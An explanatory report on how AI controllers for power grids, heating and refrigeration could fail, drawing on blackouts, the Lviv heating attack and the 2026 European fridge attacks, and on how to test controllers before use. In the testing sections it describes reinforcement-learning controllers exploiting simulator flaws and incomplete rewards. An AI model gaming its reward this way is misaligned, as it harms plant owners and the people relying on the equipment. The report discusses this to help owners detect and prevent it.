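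Bell suggests adding a small random delay before each device switches. If the 500,000 heat pumps start at random moments over ten minutes, demand rises by about 2.5 MW per second, which ordinary generators can follow. The delay has to be in the heat pump, because a delay in the central program would fail along with the program. He also wants the industry to manage updates to controller software properly. An owner could start by sending an update to 1 per cent of the devices, which here would put 15 MW at risk instead of 1,500 MW.

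### The North American blackout of 2003

A program that controls no power can also be a single point of failure, meaning that its failure alone disables a whole function. On 14 August 2003, the software that raised alarms in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working shortly after 14:14. It gave no sign that it had stopped, and a screen with no new alarms looks the same as it does when nothing is wrong. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) found that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the failure.

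During that time, three high-voltage lines touched trees and went out of service, and their power moved to other lines. The operators didn't know and "took no action" that might have contained the outage, according to the inquiry's interim findings, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The result was a cascading failure, in which each disconnection overloads or destabilises the rest of the grid and causes further disconnections. About 50 million people lost power in eight states and Canada.

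If FirstEnergy's staff had known that their alarms had failed, they could have asked their neighbours and MISO, which coordinated the region's grid, to watch the area more closely. NERC notes that no specific procedure required them to do so. Inaccurate input data had also made MISO's state estimator ineffective from about 12:15. The two faults had different causes, but together they left fewer people able to notice what was happening in Ohio.

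The alarm program that failed was conventional automation, and no AI controller was involved. The inquiry's final report lists the program's silent failure among the direct causes, according to The Register (2004). Investigators also looked for a cyber-attack and found that viruses and terrorists played no part.

The trees and the overloaded lines would have been there with or without the software, but its failure took away the time people had to intervene. The US energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, judged that the blackout was largely preventable until the problem had grown too big to stop. A learned model that sorts thousands of alarms into a short list for operators could do the same damage if it failed without anyone noticing, even though it would sit on the advisory rung of the ladder of authority. A partial defence is a heartbeat, a signal the program sends every few seconds to a separate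 device, which alerts staff when the signal stops. It wouldn't help if the program kept running but left important alarms off its list.

### The Virginia data centres in 2024

In Virginia the failure came from the customers' side. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how relays disconnected the line within a fraction of a second. Other devices then reconnected it automatically in case the fault had gone, as it often has after a lightning strike. This fault was permanent, so it recurred each time the line was reconnected. The area had six faults in 82 seconds, during which the voltage dropped to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, and the line's protection cleared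 all of them correctly.

About 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres, dropped off the grid during these faults, though the utilities had disconnected none of it. Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over when the grid voltage dips, and many return to the grid as soon as the dip ends. But some are also set to switch to backup power after repeated dips, typically three within a minute, and stay on it until somebody reconnects them by hand. The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and at that moment about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours.

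The rule is sensible for one building, because repeated dips may mean worse is coming. It became a common cause because so many buildings in one area used similar rules. Their owners shared no control system, and each building's equipment worked as its designers intended.

Grid operators could see demand fall and voltage rise, but they had not expected it. Voltage peaked at 7 per cent above nominal, and they brought it back to its normal range by switching off local capacitor banks, which raise voltage. The lost demand was small for the interconnected grid of eastern North America, so frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz and returned to 60 Hz in about four minutes. On the 150 GW·s grid in the calculation above, losing the same amount of demand would have raised the frequency by 0.25 Hz in the first second if nothing had responded.

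NERC blames most of the loss on the interaction between the reconnecting line and the counting rule, and does not attribute any of it to an AI controller. The servers may have been running AI programs, but that did not affect the decision to disconnect. NERC recommends that grid companies require models of how large customers react to faults, study how much load one fault could remove, and agree on how fast those customers may reconnect.

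The same thing has since happened on a larger scale. PJM reports that on 22 July 2026 a mechanical failure on another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia led data centres to drop 2,970 MW of demand. The voltage rose as a result, causing a short cascade in which another 1,099 MW disconnected. Total demand on PJM's grid fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes and reports no significant effect on reliability.

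### The Iberian blackout of 2025

In Spain the cascade didn't stop after the second wave. Rising voltage caused it. Most Spanish solar and wind farms were set up to hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they produced. For example, a plant that produces 500 MW and absorbs 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) would absorb only 50 after cutting its output to 250 MW. The voltage nearby would rise, and nothing in the plant's settings would make it counteract the rise. If the voltage rose far enough, protection would disconnect the next plant, and its absorption would be lost too.

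ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give the order of events on 28 April:

- Between 12:03 and 12:22, power and voltage swung back and forth in two episodes. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which had the side effect of raising the voltage.
- From 12:32:00, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage started to climb.
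- At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected, and 355 MW of generation went with it.
- At 12:33:16, another 727 MW went in Badajoz, and within two seconds a further 928 MW in several provinces.
- At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Protection cut the alternating-current lines to France two seconds later.

The loss of step came only 22 seconds after the first large disconnection. Spain had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but people had to switch them by hand. They had disconnected some a few minutes earlier, when the swings pushed the voltage low. About 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

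Operators had little warning. Digital Substation reports that the grid had passed every N-1 calculation that morning, and at 12:32 the swings had died down. The control rooms couldn't see the output of solar installations below 1 MW, many on rooftops, and data from inverter manufacturers suggest that these disconnected in large numbers as voltage rose. The safety margins also failed. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt lines to reach 435 kV, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Protection on some generators acted below the required voltage or without the required delay. Modern Power Systems reports that the voltage on the 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kV at the moment of the Granada trip, within the ordinary European range.

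ENTSO-E's tree of causes includes plants with a fixed reactive-power ratio, conventional power stations that did not control voltage as they should have, and reactors that had to be operated manually, but no AI controller. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that the owners of some plants had no fault recordings, so the cause of those disconnections remains unknown. Perhaps some of those plants had unusual software, but the known settings are enough to explain how the cascade grew. Damian Cortinas, chair of ENTSO-E's board, said that nothing in the panel's earlier findings pointed to a cyber-attack, according to The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

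The frequency calculation would not have predicted this blackout, since the panel found that even much more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe. An AI controller that adjusts a group of solar farms to follow prices could cause the same kind of voltage rise while staying well within its megawatt limit, because the rise in Spain depended on how quickly output changed and how much reactive power accompanied the change. An assessor should ask how each plant affects the local voltage when its output drops within seconds, and how close the neighbouring plants' protection is to tripping.

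### What stops a cascade

The last automatic defence is load shedding, in which under-frequency relays disconnect customers in stages, of which Britain has eight. Disconnecting too many at once would push the frequency too high and trip more generators. If the first stage removes 1 GW of demand from the 150 GW·s grid that is short of 1.5 GW, the shortage shrinks to 0.5 GW. The frequency then falls at 0.08 Hz per second, a third of the earlier rate, which gives reserves more time to respond. If they still don't respond, the second stage removes another block of demand.

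Relays usually disconnect whole local lines, including any solar panels that customers on those lines own. If a line has 10 MW of demand and 8 MW of solar output, disconnecting it reduces the shortage by only 2 MW. If it has 12 MW of solar output, disconnecting it makes the shortage 4 MW worse. Bell questions whether Britain's scheme, as currently configured, would prevent a collapse on a grid with many small generators and little stored energy. The Iberian panel suggested blocking a relay when power is flowing out of its line.

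Load shedding is also unsuited to some failures. In Spain and Portugal it worked as designed but didn't stop the collapse, because its designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of power and the problem was excess voltage. Disconnecting customers may even have pushed the voltage higher, since lightly loaded lines raise it. An assessor shouldn't count load shedding as a reserve in any case, because if a controller's worst error triggers it, the error has already caused a power cut.

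Another way to contain a cascade is islanding, which means separating part of a grid so that it runs on its own. Protection systems did this at the French border in 2025, and the rest of Europe was almost undisturbed. The separated part survives only if its generation roughly matches its demand. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes an island that failed. After a broken wire took out a 400-kilovolt line and generation fell unexpectedly, other lines overloaded and disconnected until one area was cut off. That area had far too little generation, load shedding couldn't make up the difference, and it collapsed immediately.

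The frequency formula shows why small islands are fragile. Suppose an area uses 2 GW, generates 1.2 GW and has 10 GW·s of kinetic energy in its rotors. Its frequency falls at 0.8 × 50 / (2 × 10), or 2 Hz per second, and passes 48.8 Hz after 0.6 seconds. If relays and breakers need 0.2 seconds to act, the frequency drops another 0.4 Hz before the first customers are disconnected.

After a collapse, operators have to restart the grid in pieces. They can bring in power from a neighbour that is still running, or use power stations that can start without outside electricity to build small islands and then join them. Spain used both methods. Power Magazine reports that several of the islands failed, including those in Galicia and Andalucía, and that operators then had to re-energise those regions from neighbouring zones. One difficulty was that renewable generation came back uncontrolled in islands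 too small to absorb it. The inventory should therefore also record what each device does automatically when the power returns.

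## Working out the worst an error could do to cooling and heating

On a grid, the assessor compares megawatts with reserves. Heating and cooling plants react more slowly, so time is the more useful measure. For each room, cabinet or building that a controller serves, the assessor needs to know how long a bad command takes to make the temperature harmful, and how long people need to notice, reach the plant and correct the error. If the correction takes longer, an automatic device has to catch the error.

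### A data hall without cooling

Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat in the room. Suppose a hall's servers draw 1 MW and the hall holds 2,000 m³ of air. That air weighs about 2,400 kg and needs about 2.4 million joules to warm by 1 °C. A megawatt is a million joules per second, so if the cooling stops:

rate of warming = 1,000,000 / 2,400,000 ≈ 0.42 °C per second, or 25 °C per minute

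This is an upper limit, because the calculation assumes that the servers keep working at full load and that all their heat stays in the air. In a real hall, the racks, floor and walls absorb much of the heat. If the hall contains 100 tonnes of equipment, mostly steel, warming that equipment by 1 °C takes about 50 million joules. If the equipment warmed as fast as the air, the temperature would rise by only a little over 1 °C per minute. The real rate is somewhere between the two figures, because metal takes time to absorb heat.

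Many servers can tolerate air of up to about 35 °C. Starting from 24 °C, the hall reaches that temperature in 26 seconds on the first assumption and in nearly ten minutes on the second. Even a short interruption in cooling can therefore heat the air to this limit before the chillers restart. Some owners keep a tank of cold water for this reason. A cubic metre of water absorbs about 42 million joules while warming by 10 °C, so about 14 m³ would cool this hall for ten minutes, provided the pumps and fans have backup power.

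The worst possible error depends on what the controller can change. If it only chooses a chilled-water temperature between 4.4 and 11.1 °C, the worst it can do is make the water a few degrees too warm. If it also decides how many chillers run, it can stop them all. In the Google and Trane trials, written rules decided how many chillers ran.

According to Microsoft's account of a cooling failure in its Australia East region, lightning struck electrical equipment about 29 km away on 30 August 2023, causing a voltage sag that shut down chillers at several data centres. Some restarted automatically, but 13 had to be restarted by hand. The night team of three went up to the roofs and worked through them one by one. By the time they reached the last five, the water in the loop was so warm that a protective interlock blocked the restart. Those five cooled two data halls that needed at least four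 of their seven chillers running. Microsoft got them running again only after servers had shut down and the water had cooled. It then increased the night team from three to seven.

The halls' two spare chillers would have covered an ordinary breakdown, but the voltage sag affected the spares as well as the running machines. The first chillers on the team's route restarted without trouble, so the same fault would probably have done little harm at a single building.

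Chillers work less well when the air outside is hot, because they release their heat into it. On 19 July 2022, when Britain recorded 40 °C for the first time, several redundant cooling systems at one of Google's London data centres failed together, and Google switched off part of the site to protect the machines. Both data centres run by Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, also failed in the heat that day. Staff went back to paper, and some systems took weeks to recover. Neither operator named an AI controller as a cause. An assessor should work out the reaction time for the hottest day on record, when the plant has the least spare capacity.

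### A building without heat

A building cools more slowly the more heat its walls and floors store, and faster the more heat it leaks. Engineers combine the two in a time constant. If a building stores 50 kilowatt-hours for each degree and loses 1 kilowatt for each degree of difference from the outside, its time constant is 50 hours. Without heating, its temperature after t hours is:

T = T outside + (T start − T outside) × e^(−t / time constant)

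If a building starts at 20 °C and it is −10 °C outside, the indoor temperature after a day without heating is −10 + 30 × e^(−24/50), or about 9 °C. The World Health Organization recommends at least 18 °C indoors. The table gives the same calculation for a leaky house and for a heavy, well-insulated block.

| Time constant | Falls to 18 °C after | Falls to 12 °C after | Temperature after 24 hours |
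|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 1.4 hours | 6 hours | −1 °C |
| 50 hours | 3.4 hours | 16 hours | 9 °C |
| 100 hours | 6.9 hours | 31 hours | 14 °C |

The formula treats the whole building as being at one temperature, but a corner flat on the top floor cools faster than a flat in the middle. It leaves out heat from people, cooking and sunshine, and the effects of wind and open windows. It also assumes that the outside temperature stays the same.

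Recovery can take longer than the outage. Suppose the heating plant can deliver 20 per cent more heat than the building needs to stay at 20 °C in this weather. If the heat returns after 24 hours, when the building has cooled to 9 °C, the building needs about 39 more hours to reach 18 °C. People then spend about 60 hours in total below 18 °C.

A partial error is harder to notice. If a controller sets the supply temperature too low and the building gets only 70 per cent of the heat it needs, the indoor temperature falls slowly towards 11 °C. It is still 19 °C after six hours and takes more than 12 hours to fall below 18 °C. By the time residents complain, the plant has been sending out water that is too cool for half a day, and the corrected water may need hours to reach them. The setpoint could look reasonable throughout. An alarm that compares the heat delivered with the heat needed in the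 current weather would catch the error much sooner than one triggered by cold rooms.

### The thermostat fault of January 2016

Homes can lose heating when the thermostat fails, even if the heating plant still works. In December 2015 Nest, a thermostat maker that Google had bought, sent its customers a software update with a bug that drained the thermostats' batteries. In January many of the thermostats switched off and left homes without heating. Matt Rogers, one of Nest's founders, told the New York Times that the bug had not shown up for about two weeks. The company said it had fixed the problem for 99.5 per cent of its customers. Some owners had to take the thermostat off the wall, charge it with a cable and restart it in nine steps.

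Nest's thermostat learns a household's habits, so it counts as a simple AI controller, but the learning had no known role in the fault. The same bug could have drained the battery of a thermostat that followed a fixed schedule.

The bug took two weeks to appear, so sending the new version to 1 per cent of devices first, as the previous section suggested for heat pumps, would have caught it only if Nest had waited longer than that before updating the rest. The repair also needed someone at home who could do it. In a leaky house at −10 °C, a frail person living alone would have had less than an hour and a half before the rooms fell below 18 °C.

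### The heating attack in Lviv

An intruder caused a longer failure in Lviv, in western Ukraine, in January 2024, leaving more than 600 apartment buildings without heating for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos, an American industrial security company, described the attack that July, using information from Ukraine's security service, and named the malware FrostyGoop.

The intruders probably got in through an internet-facing router about nine months earlier. The heating company had not properly separated that router, its management servers and its heating controllers, so access to one gave access to the others. The intruders replaced the controllers' software with an older version that lacked monitoring, then sent commands that made the controllers report wrong measurements. The heating system malfunctioned, and the staff could not trust the readings on their screens. Dragos did not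 blame a known group, though it reported connections from internet addresses in Moscow. The controllers were conventional automation, and nothing in Dragos's account suggests that the intruders or the heating company used AI.

At −5 °C outside, a building with a 50-hour time constant would fall from 20 °C to about 5 °C in 48 hours. Many flats were probably warmer than that, because people who lose their heating switch on electric heaters. But those heaters add load to the grid, and Ukraine's grid was already short of power because of Russian attacks.

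Defenders should keep some thermometers whose readings the heating controllers cannot alter, for example in a sample of the flats. These would have shown that the buildings were getting cold, whatever the control room displayed. A later attack on Polish combined heat and power plants did not interrupt the heat supply.

### The refrigeration attacks of October and November 2026

Attackers reached many more sites on the night of 11–12 October 2026, when they changed the settings of refrigeration controllers in France. The Los Angeles Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026) reports that the attack affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets, with temperatures of 50 °C for about six hours. The supermarket chain Intermarché reported losses of "tens of millions of euros" in one day. *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some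 caused fires* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack also caused at least 15 fires and that the victims included butchers, a slaughterhouse and food-processing plants. Some shops in Belgium and the Netherlands had the same trouble.

The attackers used the defrost function, which every such system needs. Ice builds up on a freezer's cooling coil, so the controller regularly stops the cooling and warms the coil to melt it. *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (Zorz, 2026) cites a report by the Belgian news agency Belga that the attackers switched units to defrost in both months. A likely cause of the fires is that heaters that normally run for minutes ran for hours.

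A defrost heater running at the wrong time can warm a freezer much faster than a power cut would. Suppose a closed freezer holds 200 kg of food at −18 °C, and each kilogram needs 2 kilojoules to warm by 1 °C. Warming the food to −10 °C takes 3,200 kilojoules. If the cooling stops and 100 watts of heat leak in from the room, this takes about nine hours. If a 2-kilowatt defrost heater is running inside, it takes 27 minutes. These figures are invented, and they ignore the ice in food that starts to melt below 0 °C, which slows the warming in both cases. They also assume a closed cabinet, and many shop cabinets have open fronts. Still, the most harmful command a refrigeration controller can give is to heat, so an assessor who considers only a loss of cooling will overestimate the time available. Scheduling defrosts would be a natural job for an AI controller, since each one uses energy.

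On the night of 1–2 November, a second wave hit shops in other countries. The counts below come from TechCentral.ie, except Carrefour's, from Outlook India, and Ikea's, from Coker (2026), *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe*.

| Retailer | Stores affected | Details |
|---|---|---|
| ICA, Sweden | 23 | Eight had to discard food |
| Carrefour, Belgium | 15 | |
| SuperValu, Ireland | 13 | Removed chilled and frozen food from the shelves |
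| Colruyt, Belgium | 5 Spar stores | Independent owners with their own refrigeration |
| Ikea, Belgium | 1 (Mons) | Freezer temperatures rose |
| Delhaize | Dozens | Operations soon back to normal |
| Kesko, Finland | "Only a handful" of 1,100 | Cause still under investigation |

UA.News' *Хакеры атаковали холодильные системы в восьми странах Европы* repeats Fortune's total for 2 November of at least 115 supermarkets in seven countries. The number of countries grew as more reports came in. Coker names nine, Martin counts at least 11, and The Korea Times' *French blood banks face cyberattack, no blood damaged* (2026) puts the total at 12. Some of the difference may come from cases like Britain, where the authorities knew of only a couple of successful attacks.

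The second wave also reached three sites of the French national blood service, EFS. Gulf News' *Cyberattack targets French blood banks* repeats a French magazine's report that the attackers programmed cold stores to reach 110 °C instead of −30 °C. No blood products were lost. *French blood service hit by Europe-wide cyberattacks on refrigeration* (Martin, 2026) quotes the service as crediting its monitoring and alarm systems for this, since they let staff regain control of the equipment or shut it down and move the stock elsewhere.

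The shops had a harder time noticing because the October attack happened overnight and, as Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* reports, the intruders disabled automated alerts. In August, the security company Claroty had warned of flaws in two widely used controllers that would let an attacker interfere with the cooling while the system still reported normal temperatures, according to Food & Drink Business. A cheap thermometer with its own battery and its own way of alerting someone would still work during such an attack.

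No freezer needs a setpoint of 110 °C, so a fixed upper limit inside the device would have blocked that command. The limit wouldn't stop a malicious defrost, because defrosting is a legitimate command. Stopping one takes a separate cut-out that ends any defrost after a set time or above a set temperature.

### Who was behind the refrigeration attacks

In the first days of November, investigators had not publicly blamed anyone for either wave. On 9 November, France blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir saboté les frigos de 700 supermarchés* (2026) says the evidence includes traces of Farsi in the infrastructure behind the attack and the fact that a propaganda outlet linked to the unit publicised the operation on 13 October. An intruder can plant words in a foreign language,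 and the outlet could have promoted someone else's attack. The accusation is more credible because France's intelligence services and its military cyber command contributed to it, and because investigators also matched tools and infrastructure to earlier reconnaissance of industrial equipment. No court has tested the evidence, though, and Iran denies involvement, according to UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*.

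The French report does not cover the November wave, which nobody has officially attributed. The method was similar, but the October attack had been in the news for three weeks by then, so others could have copied it. Xavier Bellekens of the security company Lupovis told Help Net Security, in *Cyberattack hits French blood banks* (2026), that his company had recorded login attempts on refrigeration controllers from 20 to 30 October. The attempts came through hosting services that Russian attackers had used before, but this is weak evidence because anybody can rent such services.

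There is no sign that either the refrigeration controllers or the intruders used AI. The controllers followed ordinary written rules, and Paul Chichester of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said "this wasn't an AI attack", according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know*.

### Why a small shared product can cause a wide failure

Each of these shops could have coped with a broken freezer, but the losses grew because hundreds of shops had bought the same few products and connected them to the internet in the same way. *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026), an alert from the French cybersecurity agency (CERT-FR), first covered two product lines from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. The agency later added controllers sold under the Copeland and Dixell brands.

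Many of the devices were old. Danfoss had ended support for one of the affected models in 2016 and for another in 2021, UA.News reports. A third was still supported, but Tom's Guide's *Cyberattaque des frigos de supermarchés* reports that owners had not installed its updates. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the French refrigerators were on the internet with default passwords. A default password is the one the factory sets, and anybody can read it in the manual. Hundreds of units often share the same one, so an intruder who gets into one shop needs little extra work to get into the next.

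The controllers were online so that they could be maintained remotely. A technician can adjust a freezer without travelling to it, and a chain can monitor temperatures in hundreds of shops at once. But the connection often belongs to a supplier, and the shop may not know how secure it is. EFS, the French blood service, said that the attack reached it through a refrigeration contractor. UNN's *In France, blood bank refrigerators were hit by cyberattacks* reports that French media named the contractor as Coolworld, which pointed to a component from another company. EFS therefore depended on a product from a company with which it had no contract.

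ICA's case shows how much it matters how a store's refrigeration is connected. All 23 affected stores had connected theirs outside the chain's centrally managed network. Colruyt's case followed the same pattern, and its affected stores belonged to independent owners. An assessor who inspects only the head office's network would miss these sites.

Repairs also take longer when many sites share a fault. In Athens, a butcher whose refrigeration unit was reset to 150 °C told Greek television that a technician needed two hours to regain control. His meat survived, but at two hours per site, 700 sites would need 1,400 hours of work. That would take 100 technicians 14 hours, more than twice as long as the French refrigerators stayed hot. A reaction time measured on one broken freezer is therefore too short for a program that runs hundreds. If one AI controller or cloud service manages the refrigeration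 of a whole chain, the assessor should assume that every shop fails on the same night and calculate how long the available technicians would need to repair them all.

Buying from a different supplier doesn't remove the problem if everybody nearby buys from that supplier too. Most British shops don't use Danfoss controllers, which helped spare them in October. But Cybernews' *Covert operation saves tens of thousands of UK fridges from rogue hackers* reports that researchers then found a serious flaw in the RDM controllers many of them do use. Government agencies, retailers and security companies took thousands of controllers off the open internet, in some cases by visiting the sites. RDM disputes the comparison with the French case and says an attacker would first have needed to obtain a piece of its hardware. It has since released a fix.

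Larger cooling plants share products too. Refindustry's *Danfoss, Copeland and Trane address controller security vulnerabilities* reports that Trane also published updates or upgrade advice in August 2026 for flaws in its building controllers. Offices and hospitals run their chillers with this kind of equipment, and an AI controller that sends setpoints through it is exposed to its flaws.

### Who is most at risk

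Blood and some medicines are harder to replace than food, and they must be kept within narrow temperature limits. Outlook India lists the French storage rules: 2 to 6 °C for red blood cells, 20 to 24 °C for platelets, and −25 °C or colder for frozen plasma. A plasma store at −30 °C can therefore warm by only five degrees before it reaches the limit. In the freezer example above, a 2-kilowatt heater would cause that much warming in about 17 minutes. EFS supplies more than 1,900 hospitals, so losing several stores at once could have affected patients far from the three sites.

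Too much cooling can also do damage. Many vaccines have to stay between 2 and 8 °C and are ruined by freezing, and a frozen vial may look normal after it thaws. An alarm that goes off only when the refrigerator gets too warm would miss a controller that makes it too cold. Hospitals and pharmacies need alarms for both, and a second refrigerator whose controller comes from another supplier.

The danger to people depends on their age and health as well as the temperature. Older people are less able to regulate their body temperature and may not feel how cold or hot a room has become. Coroners in British Columbia counted 619 heat deaths in the heatwave of June 2021. Of these, 98 per cent happened indoors, and about two-thirds were of people aged 70 or older. Most of the victims' homes had no working air conditioning, so the figures give some idea of what a cooling failure could do in a care home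 during similar weather.

An owner who connects an AI controller to a block of flats or a care home should therefore decide how quickly someone must respond to a fault based on the most vulnerable resident. A flat at 12 °C is unpleasant for a healthy adult with a coat and a car, but for a bedridden person of 85, the time to respond runs out soon after the room falls below 18 °C, about three and a half hours into the example above. If that happens at two in the morning, the thermometer may go unchecked until breakfast.

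## Testing an AI controller before it is connected

An owner can find many of the errors described so far before the controller can cause them. The tests below start with those that can't harm the plant, and the controller should pass each one before moving to the next. The owner should also decide beforehand which results would stop the process, because people tend to excuse a bad result when a project is nearly finished.

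| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Whether the model predicts what the plant did | What the plant would have done under other commands | Predictions barely change when the commands change |
| Simulation with forced outages | Behaviour in failures too dangerous to cause on purpose | Anything the simulator leaves out | The controller breaks a hard limit, or fails where the existing rules cope |
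| Shadow running beside the operators | How it handles live data and real sensor faults | The effects of its own commands | It proposes a command that would have broken a hard limit |
| Limited live trial | The effects of its commands on a small part of the plant | Rare events and effects of scale | It exceeds an agreed tolerance, or control doesn't return to the old system |
| Wider use | Results over several seasons and sites | Failures that haven't happened yet | The same fault appears at two sites |

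### Replay of past data

In a replay, engineers feed the controller stored readings and compare its predictions with what happened. Replaying a year of records takes minutes or hours and exposes crashes, missing data and wrong units. However, the records contain only the results of the old controls' commands. If the old rules always cooled the water to 7 °C, engineers cannot use the records to check what would have happened at 9 °C.

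This was a serious problem for Luo and colleagues, who had no accurate simulator of the plant and less than a year of records. Their early models predicted energy use well while ignoring the settings the controller was supposed to choose. The average prediction error, the usual score for such a model, didn't reveal this flaw.

The team therefore borrowed the unit test from software engineering, which checks one small piece of behaviour at a time. They took data recorded at one moment, changed a single setting in the model's input and checked whether the prediction moved as engineers expected. For example, when the cooling demand is about 200 tons (roughly 700 kilowatts of heat), two chillers use more electricity than one, but at 800 tons they use less. A model that predicts the same consumption for one chiller as for two hasn't learned what an extra chiller does. The team tested a few dozen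 such relationships and combined the results into one score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. They accepted some changes that improved this score but increased the ordinary prediction error.

Unit tests only cover relationships that engineers already know. A replay can also show how accurately a model predicts in unfamiliar conditions, if engineers leave some of the recorded conditions out of its training data. For example, they might train the model without the two hottest weeks on record and then replay those weeks. If the prediction error is three times as large as in ordinary weather, the model shouldn't control the plant in a heatwave.

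### Simulation with forced outages

A simulator lets engineers disconnect a power line or stop a pump as often as they like. Most grid controllers also learn in a simulator, since no operator would allow trial and error on a real grid. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) describes how the French grid operator RTE developed the simulator Grid2Op for this purpose, along with a series of competitions named Learning to Run a Power Network. According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the simulated network grew from 20 lines in 2019 to 59 in 2020.

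*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results of the best-documented round of the competition, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. Each controller ran a simulated grid through 24 separate weeks, two from each month, in five-minute steps. It could reroute power by switching equipment, or change the output of power stations at a cost. One track included an opponent that disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, the entrants didn't know in advance what share of the energy would be renewable. A controller scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as a controller that did nothing, and 80 for completing the week. It could earn up to 20 more points by cutting operating costs.

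A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59.26 and 51.06. In the track with the opponent, every controller failed in the same 9 of the 24 weeks, almost all of them in winter, when demand was high. In the other track, every controller failed in the same 7 weeks, all of which had renewable shares of 27 or 32 per cent. The training data included shares of up to 30 per cent, so some of these failures happened within the range the controllers had trained on. Poor performance in unfamiliar or extreme conditions often appears as failures clustered in one season or one kind of weather. Average scores do not show these clusters, so an assessor should ask for the result of every scenario.

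Perhaps no controller could have kept the grid running in some of those weeks. Engineers can check whether the learned model is at fault by running the existing rules, or a simple alternative, through the same scenarios. In the renewables track, a program with no learned model came second with 49.32 points. It simulated the effects of 200 useful switching actions before choosing. All the top ten entries in both tracks also simulated their options before acting, so even the best learned policies used physical calculations.

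One team did well on the scenarios used for feedback but lost 10 points on the hidden ones used for the final ranking. It had overfitted, meaning it had tuned its controller to the particular cases it could see. An owner should keep some scenarios hidden from the developers, and replace them once the developers have used the results to fix something.

Later work has made the tasks harder. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) extend them to a month of operation, with planned maintenance and sudden outages, in *RL2Grid*, a benchmark developed with French, British and German grid operators. They report that existing methods struggle, and that simulators must become more realistic before anyone can use such controllers on a real grid. Short runs are still common, though. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), each run ended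 after at most 200 steps, which is less than 17 hours if a step is five minutes.

### A simulator that flatters the controller

Reinforcement learning trains a model to do whatever earns the most reward, which can include exploiting mistakes in the simulator. If the simulator lets chillers restart immediately, for example, the model may learn to save electricity by stopping them for a few minutes at a time. Real chillers restart too slowly for that, so the plant would overheat.

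Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that an inaccurate model of the system can lead to unsafe actions. They found few trials on real equipment, and most of those were in buildings, where the risks are low. Grid researchers rely mainly on simulation. Even a method that guarantees safe behaviour in theory may lose that guarantee on a real system that differs from the model.

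Engineers can test the simulator itself by giving it the starting conditions of a real disturbance and checking whether it reproduces what followed. They can also vary its assumptions, for example by making pumps 10 per cent weaker or delaying every response by a minute. If a small change turns a good result into a failure, the controller probably depends on details that the simulator may have wrong. If the simulator leaves out voltage, engineers can't use it to test how the controller would handle a collapse like the Iberian one, however many outages they simulate.

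### A reward that leaves something out

Even in an accurate simulator, a controller can also behave badly if its reward omits something the owner cares about. If the reward counts only electricity, the controller isn't penalized for wearing out the machines. The Baidu team rewarded its controller only for keeping the grid running as long as possible. No team, including Baidu's, earned the extra points for continuously reducing energy losses.

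Testers can find gaps in a controller's reward by measuring what it leaves out. For a cooling plant, this includes the number of starts per chiller, valve movements, humidity and the temperature of the warmest room. If a controller cuts electricity use by 5 per cent but raises the starts of one chiller from four a day to eight, that chiller starts 1,460 more times a year, and the repairs may cost more than the electricity saved. Checking only averages can miss a similar problem, since a building can have a comfortable average temperature while one flat is at 14 °C. The operators usually know what else to measure because they get the complaints.

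### Wrong sensor readings

Testing how a controller handles bad data requires a simulator that keeps the true state of the plant separate from the readings the controller receives. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, use this method on controllers that relieve overloaded power lines. They change the readings but not the simulated grid, so any extra damage comes from the controller's response.

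Tjhay and colleagues first imitate ordinary faults, in which a reading drops to zero or becomes wrong by a random factor for half an hour on average. In two further tests, they search, as an intruder might, for the false readings that would mislead the controller most. They mostly limit these changes to 10 per cent, which the grid's usual data checks may miss. They then measure how much reward the controller loses, how often its decision changes and how long the grid keeps running. They also record which readings have the most influence, so an owner can decide which sensors to duplicate or protect first.

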